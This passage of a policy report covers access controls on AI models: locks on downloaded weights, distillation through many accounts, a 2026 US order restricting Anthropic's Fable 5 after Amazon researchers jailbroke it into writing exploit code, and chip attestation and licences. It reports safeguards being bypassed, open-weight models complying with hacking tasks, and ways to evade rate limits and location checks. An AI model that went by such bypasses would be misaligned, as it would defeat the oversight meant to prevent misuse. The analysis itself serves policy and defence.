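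Biology is similar, since human immune systems can't be patched like software. Governments could use a delay to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, but they rarely pass and enforce a law within four months. The delay still postpones the danger. By the specialists' estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI that let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus would add 0.95 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. If that risk is spread evenly over the year, keeping the ability out of reach for four months avoids about 0.3 percentage points of it. That is a real benefit for an epidemic this deadly, but it comes only once, whereas better DNA screening would reduce the risk every year.

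### Locks on a downloaded model

Developers could worry less about the lag if software could enforce rules on a model after people had downloaded it. This is difficult because the user of a downloaded model also controls the machine it runs on. The user can change the program that decides whether to answer a request, which they can't do when that program runs on a provider's server. The model also has to be in a usable form while it runs, so whatever protects the weights has to come off at that point, on a machine the developer can't see.

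A licence key is the simplest software-based access control. The program requires a key before it starts the model, and may check the key with the developer over the internet. This stops honest customers from using more copies than they paid for. But the check is separate from the model, so a user who has the weights can run them with other software. Microsoft's DialoGPT had the same weakness, since users could replace the program code that was left out of its release.

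Encrypting a model's weights protects them better against thieves than against paying customers. A thief without the key can't use the encrypted file, but a customer's computer needs the key to run the model. Special chips may be able to keep the key from the computer's owner, though ordinary software can't.

Some researchers have tried to build access control into the model itself. Deep-Lock, the secret-key scheme from Shevlane's 2022 paper, has no separate check to remove, because the model performs badly without the key. However, an approved virologist could give her key to an attacker, and the developer couldn't cancel it as OpenAI can cancel an account. If the developer has only trained the model to hide an ability from people without the key, the ability is still in the weights, and further training may bring it back.

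MimosaNet, which makes an altered model fail, might stop an attacker from retraining a model to remove its refusals. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or getting help that the unaltered model already gives. Several recent open-weight models will help with harmful tasks without being altered. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and UK AISI found that V4-Pro only occasionally refused hacking tasks and usually complied if asked again.

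Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. It can protect a company's trade secrets, since a competitor who gets the program may not be able to work out how it was made. It does little against misuse, because an attacker can use a model without understanding it.

Developers can also try to make a model resist fine-tuning. Refusal training doesn't achieve this, but leaving the knowledge out has worked better in tests. Separate modules like those in Roland and colleagues' 2026 experiment, described earlier, could let developers combine publication with access control. A developer could train one model with a virology module, delete the module, and publish the rest. Vetted researchers could use the complete model on the developer's server. The published file would have no access restriction for an attacker to bypass, because it would not contain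 the module.

The evidence for this is still limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed subjects with only about half a million tokens, roughly the length of four novels, and a determined attacker could collect far more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed, 3,500 times as many as the model Roland's team tested. A larger model may also work out some of the missing virology from the ordinary biology it has learned, or from papers the user gives it.

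Even an access-control method that worked perfectly would protect only the models whose developers used it, so an attacker could avoid the restrictions by downloading one capable open-weight model released without them.

### Copying a hosted model through its answers

A provider can keep its weights secret and still lose some of its model's abilities through distillation, in which a copier trains a second model, the student, on answers from the hosted one, the teacher. For a request *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

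−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the student gives to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the total. At 0.9 it adds only about 0.1. The copier never sees the teacher's weights and doesn't need them. If the student's developer publishes its weights, anyone can download part of what the teacher could do, without the teacher's classifiers or account checks.

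A provider can slow down copying by limiting requests. Suppose a copier wants a million answers and the limit is 200 per account per day. One account would need nearly 14 years, but 100 accounts would need 50 days and 1,000 would need five. The limit therefore only works if the provider also makes it hard to open many accounts. Identity checks help, but if each false identity cost $50, 1,000 would cost $50,000, which is not much for a company that trains large models.

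The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of collecting show the problem on a larger scale. If the three had used 10,000 accounts, each would have averaged 1,600 exchanges, or 20 a day over 80 days. An active customer might send about that many. A limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop ordinary programmers, so the provider has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or requests that follow the same pattern.

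The proxy services Qian investigated are harder to recognise as a source of training data. The questions sent through them come from many real people who want answers, so the traffic doesn't look like a copying campaign.

In July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies and raised the possibility of sanctions, @IT reports. An accusation doesn't establish how much a model owes to distillation. Chinese developers also do their own research, and the lag alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

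Access tiers offer some protection against distillation. If ordinary accounts can't get working attack code, a student model trained on their conversations won't learn it from them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on ExploitBench than the leading American models. This would fit with its better results on general tests, although Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking. The protection is incomplete, because a student model that has learned to program and reason well from permitted answers gives developers a better starting point for adding hacking skills from other sources.

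The surest way to prevent distillation is to admit very few users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Someone trying to copy the model then has few accounts to impersonate or buy, and unusual volumes of requests are easier to notice. But the organisations Anthropic leaves out for this reason lose the months they could have spent repairing their software.

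## Whether law and hardware can supply what software lacks

Access software can't detect what an approved user intends, and it has no effect on a model running on an attacker's machine. A law can punish people for misusing a model wherever they run it, and a chip could in principle block the model from running. The clearest example of legal control over a hosted model came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied within hours, but only by cutting off every customer.

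### The order and the reasons for it

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, three days before the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking requests and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

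Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order on Friday 12 June. Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to a foreign person anywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

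The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic says he gave no specific details of the danger, and the company inferred that officials were worried about the jailbreak.

Most of the government's case came out later. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation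 of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments.

Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was serious. It tested whether eight other models could produce the same exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from Chinese or Russian intelligence. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and badly wanted its models back on sale. It also says that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high, which outsiders can't determine without seeing the assessment.

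### Why Anthropic cut off everybody

The order divided users partly by nationality, a distinction Anthropic's software didn't make. The company says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

The legal definition of a foreign person makes users hard to sort. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with any organisation incorporated elsewhere. An internet address shows roughly where somebody is, but not whether they meet that definition. A French tourist in Boston would look like any local customer, although the order barred her from using Fable 5. A passport check would identify the tourist but would also turn away a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States, unless he could upload proof of his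 status.

Business accounts are even harder. A company may use one API key for its whole staff, or for a product with thousands of customers who have no direct contact with Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, a customer that later sued over the order, had employees in Canada. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have had to ask such companies to sort their own staff and users, and then trust the results.

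Even an accurate nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of prosecution. Suppose 100 million people use a model, half of them are foreign, and the check wrongly admits one foreign user in 1,000. The provider would still be giving 50,000 people access in breach of the order. In his letter, Lutnick threatened prosecution and set no acceptable error rate, so shutting everyone out was the safe choice for the company. A classifier that wrongly admits one bad request in 1,000 would count as very good, so a legal prohibition can be much stricter than the software used to enforce it.

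If Anthropic had been given notice, it might have collected proof of nationality in advance and let verified Americans in the United States keep their access. A provider that already runs a programme like OpenAI's Daybreak has part of the system this requires, since it has seen its members' identity documents, but it has checked only a small fraction of its users.

The shutdown also left an odd pattern of access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, the earlier model, to roughly 200 organisations, and that some of them kept it, including two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. Lutnick had named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in his letter, which may be why some users kept the older preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, although nobody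 had suggested that it was likely to misuse the model.

### Whether sending an answer abroad is an export

The order's legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department inform a company that specific exports need a licence because of the risk that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

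The second kind of notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, but Lutnick applied this one to all foreigners worldwide. The regulation he cited is about named countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that there were public grounds for fearing foreign military use of the models, but finds no precedent for applying the rule so broadly.

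Another objection is that Anthropic hadn't exported anything. The weights stayed on its servers, and customers abroad only sent questions and received answers. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reasons that Congress would hardly need the bill if the department already had that power.

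The Harvard Law Review essay considers that Commerce could reply that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers, so access to the answers might amount to access to the technology. The essay counters by pointing to how the same regulations treat ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, counts as an export, but giving them the version that only a computer can read does not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct much of the source from it. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't count as an export just because developers could use it for distillation.

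Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that the government might control: the weights, certain dangerous answers, and any use of the model. Export law fits the weights best. But a ban on exporting the weights wouldn't affect the customers of a hosted model, who never receive them, and it might bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from repairing the safeguards. The regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation, according to the Harvard essay, so they would probably not cover an open-weight model after its release. Export law is therefore strongest over the weights of hosted models, where software already controls access.

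Controlling dangerous answers looks more promising. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled equipment, and working attack code might qualify. But in practice a classifier would have to decide which of millions of answers qualified before they left the server. The law would add a penalty, but identifying those answers accurately would still depend on the same software that the Amazon researchers had got around.

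No court ruled on these issues. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

Four members of Congress, from both parties, also objected to the procedure. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether open-weight models had the same capability, whether he had judged every developer by the same standard, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later told the House committee that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

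### From nationality to a list of names

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The original order still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for every organisation not on the list.

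The change made the order much easier to enforce, because Anthropic could look up which organisation an account belonged to but not a user's nationality. A French engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5 without a passport check. An American hospital that wasn't on the list still had no access, although the original order hadn't barred Americans from using the model in the United States.

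However, a list of organisations is a crude way to choose which individuals get access. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April got in through someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors, and a government list wouldn't have stopped them.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. DW reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

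The dispute ended with a software restriction on one kind of request, which applied to Americans and foreigners alike and was far narrower than the order. A provider can also withdraw a single feature, put risky requests behind an identity check, or limit a model to vetted users, and a law could require any of these before a complete shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard process for evaluating the risks and proportionate remedies. By his count, the models were unavailable for 18 days.

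One missing piece is an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what other available tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

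On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first two, though officials might have scored it higher. A published scale would at least have shown where Anthropic and the officials disagreed, and a law could tie each remedy to a score. But the scale would apply to the companies drafting it, among others, so a government that adopted it would need its own testers to do the scoring.

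### GPT-5.6 Sol and approval before release

OpenAI avoided a similar recall by limiting its next model from the start. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. The government had asked for the limit, as Gold (2026) reports in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*. Before the release, OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do. In the announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, it described the recipients as a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government.

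This control was more precise than the one on Fable 5 because nobody was using GPT-5.6 Sol yet. OpenAI only had to switch on 20 accounts, whereas Anthropic had to decide which of its existing users to switch off. OpenAI's customers also avoided building products on a model that became unavailable three days after its release, as Fable 5 did.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the norm. Axios reports that the company called the government's reviews unsustainable. Officials can consider 20 names one at a time, but Daybreak has thousands of members, and a general release has millions of users. To control access on that scale, a government would have to write rules about who qualifies and leave the provider to apply them. The provider's identity checks would then limit how well the rules worked, as they did in June.

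Under the voluntary framework in the president's executive order of 2 June, developers also agree with officials on trusted partners for early access. But companies had just seen what could happen to a developer that fell out with the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the framework.

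The threat may be more useful to the government than the order was. It encourages developers to find jailbreaks before release, when fixing them doesn't interrupt anybody's work. But it also depends on a power no court has confirmed, and developers have to guess what would satisfy officials, who haven't published the test they apply. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a clear and transparent process.

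These controls work because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies running models on servers they control. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that such models stay in the United States while people everywhere use them through the cloud. Lutnick could make Fable 5 unavailable worldwide with one letter, but he had no such power over Kimi K2.7.

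### What a chip can check

A government can't order the provider to switch off a downloaded model, because no provider is running it. Hardware controls are meant to help by acting on the machine instead. The basic one is remote attestation, which lets a distant party check what software a machine is running. It usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
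2. When the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. A verifier sends the machine a random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprint.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. The random number stops the owner from sending in an old report.

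Chips with this feature already exist. Nvidia announced one for data centres, the H100, in 2022. A developer could use such a chip to let a hospital run a restricted model on the hospital's own machines. The developer would send the weights in encrypted form and release the key only after the chip had proved it was running approved software, including the access checks. The hospital could then keep its questions private without getting a usable copy of the model.

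The protection depends on the same unproven tamper resistance as location reports, because anyone who extracts the private key can make an ordinary computer pass for an approved one. Attestation also does not restrict anyone who already has the weights in usable form, because they don't need to request the decryption key.

To constrain that person, the chip itself would have to block the model. It would need a list of permitted models, because changing one weight out of billions gives a file a new fingerprint, which would get it past a list of forbidden ones. The chip would have to block everything else, including students' experiments and hospitals' fine-tuned versions, until somebody registered it. Gomes's proposal to run the most capable models only as registered copies comes close to this, though he would limit it to approved machines.

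Location reporting, which times a chip's reply to a challenge, has narrower uses. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. A reply after nine milliseconds puts the chip within 1,350 kilometres. That is a large area, so a server might instead assume typical internet speeds, at which a signal covers perhaps 100 kilometres per millisecond, and estimate 450 kilometres. The owner can exploit that assumption. A direct fibre line carries signals at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 900 kilometres away could reply in nine milliseconds and seem to be only half as far away as it is. Using the speed of light prevents the deception but gives a vaguer answer, which may not separate one country from its neighbour.

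Location reports help enforce export rules on chips, which makes it harder for someone in a prohibited country to run very large models. They don't hinder an attacker who runs a downloaded model in a permitted country.

### Licences and throttles

A chip licence binds even people who hold the weights, because the chip's firmware (the built-in software that operates it) counts all the computing the chip does, whichever model it runs. The question is how much computing a licence could allow and still stop misuse.

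A standard rule of thumb is that a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to write each token and about 6*N* to train on each token. Take a downloaded model with 70 billion weights and a chip that usefully performs 400 trillion operations per second:

| Task | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Write an answer of 2,000 tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 seconds |
| Fine-tune on 500,000 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 9 minutes |
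| Train from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 500 years |

Real machines write answers more slowly than this, because they spend much of the time fetching the weights from memory. But training a model takes so much more computing than answering a question that this hardly matters. A licence for one day's computing would be useless to somebody secretly training a new model, but would still allow roughly 120,000 answers. A licence small enough to prevent an attacker from getting a few dangerous answers would make the chip useless to everyone else. Licences are therefore suited to controlling who can train a large model, but do very little to control who can use one.

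A chip could be more selective if harmful work used different calculations from harmless work. Nvidia tried something like this in 2021 with the RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games. It designed the card to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit in some set-ups. Mining was also easy to detect because it repeats one known calculation. An AI model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is explaining surface proteins to a student or to an attacker, so the chip has no better way to tell the two uses apart than the provider did.

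These are the main hardware mechanisms, with their effect on somebody who already has a usable copy of the weights:

| Mechanism | Effect on somebody holding the weights | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | None, unless a law or a data centre requires the report | Data-centre chips that exist today |
| Encrypted weights, unlocked after attestation | None; protects only copies that are still encrypted | Existing chips, if they can resist tampering by the owner |
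| Location reporting | None on the model; can reveal a chip in a prohibited country | A chip with a protected key, plus servers to measure the delay |
| Licences and throttling | Can stop or slow all work on that chip | New firmware, and probably new chips if the owner mustn't be able to reset the count |
| Refusing unregistered models | Could stop the model on that chip | New chips, a register of permitted models and somebody to run it |

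Locks on new chips would also take a long time to affect misuse. If every manufacturer added a perfect lock to its chips starting next year, and the world's total computing power doubled annually, unlocked chips would still make up an eighth of the total after three years. A developer trying to train a leading model in secret might struggle to gather enough of them. But an attacker needs only one machine to run a downloaded model, and millions of old ones would still be available.

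### Gaps and proposed remedies

Law and hardware help most where software controls are already fairly strong. A government can compel a provider to act, and hardware attestation can help the provider guard its weights. Once a model is on an attacker's computer, the usable remedies are mostly penalties after the fact and controls on what the attacker does next, such as ordering DNA.

| Gap in software control | Proposed remedy | Readiness |
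|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identities | A legal duty to verify customers, like the one on American banks | Established in banking; OpenAI checks Daybreak members under its own rules |
| An approved user misuses the model | Criminal penalties, with the provider's logs as evidence | Available now, but mostly after the harm |
| A jailbreak of a hosted model | A government order to fix, restrict or withdraw it | Used in June 2026, on legal authority that no court tested |
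| A dangerous model is about to go on general release | Government testing and a list of approved first users | Used for GPT-5.6 Sol; voluntary, and hard to extend beyond short lists |
| Theft of the weights | Encryption, with keys released only to attested chips | The chips exist; their resistance to physical tampering is unproven |
| Distillation through many accounts | Contract and intellectual property claims, or sanctions | Claims are possible now but hard to enforce abroad; the White House raised sanctions in July 2026 |
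| Large-scale retraining of a copied model | Chip licences and signed logs of training | Proposed; small fine-tuning runs would escape them |
| Use of powerful chips in prohibited countries | Export licences and location reporting | Licences are in force but smugglers evade them; location reports can be fooled |
| A similar model is free to download | Penalties for misuse; chips that run only registered models | Penalties are available now; the chips are a proposal and would leave old machines untouched |
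| The attacker already has the answer | Compulsory screening of DNA orders; faster repair of software | Some DNA suppliers screen by choice; repairs are under way but slow |
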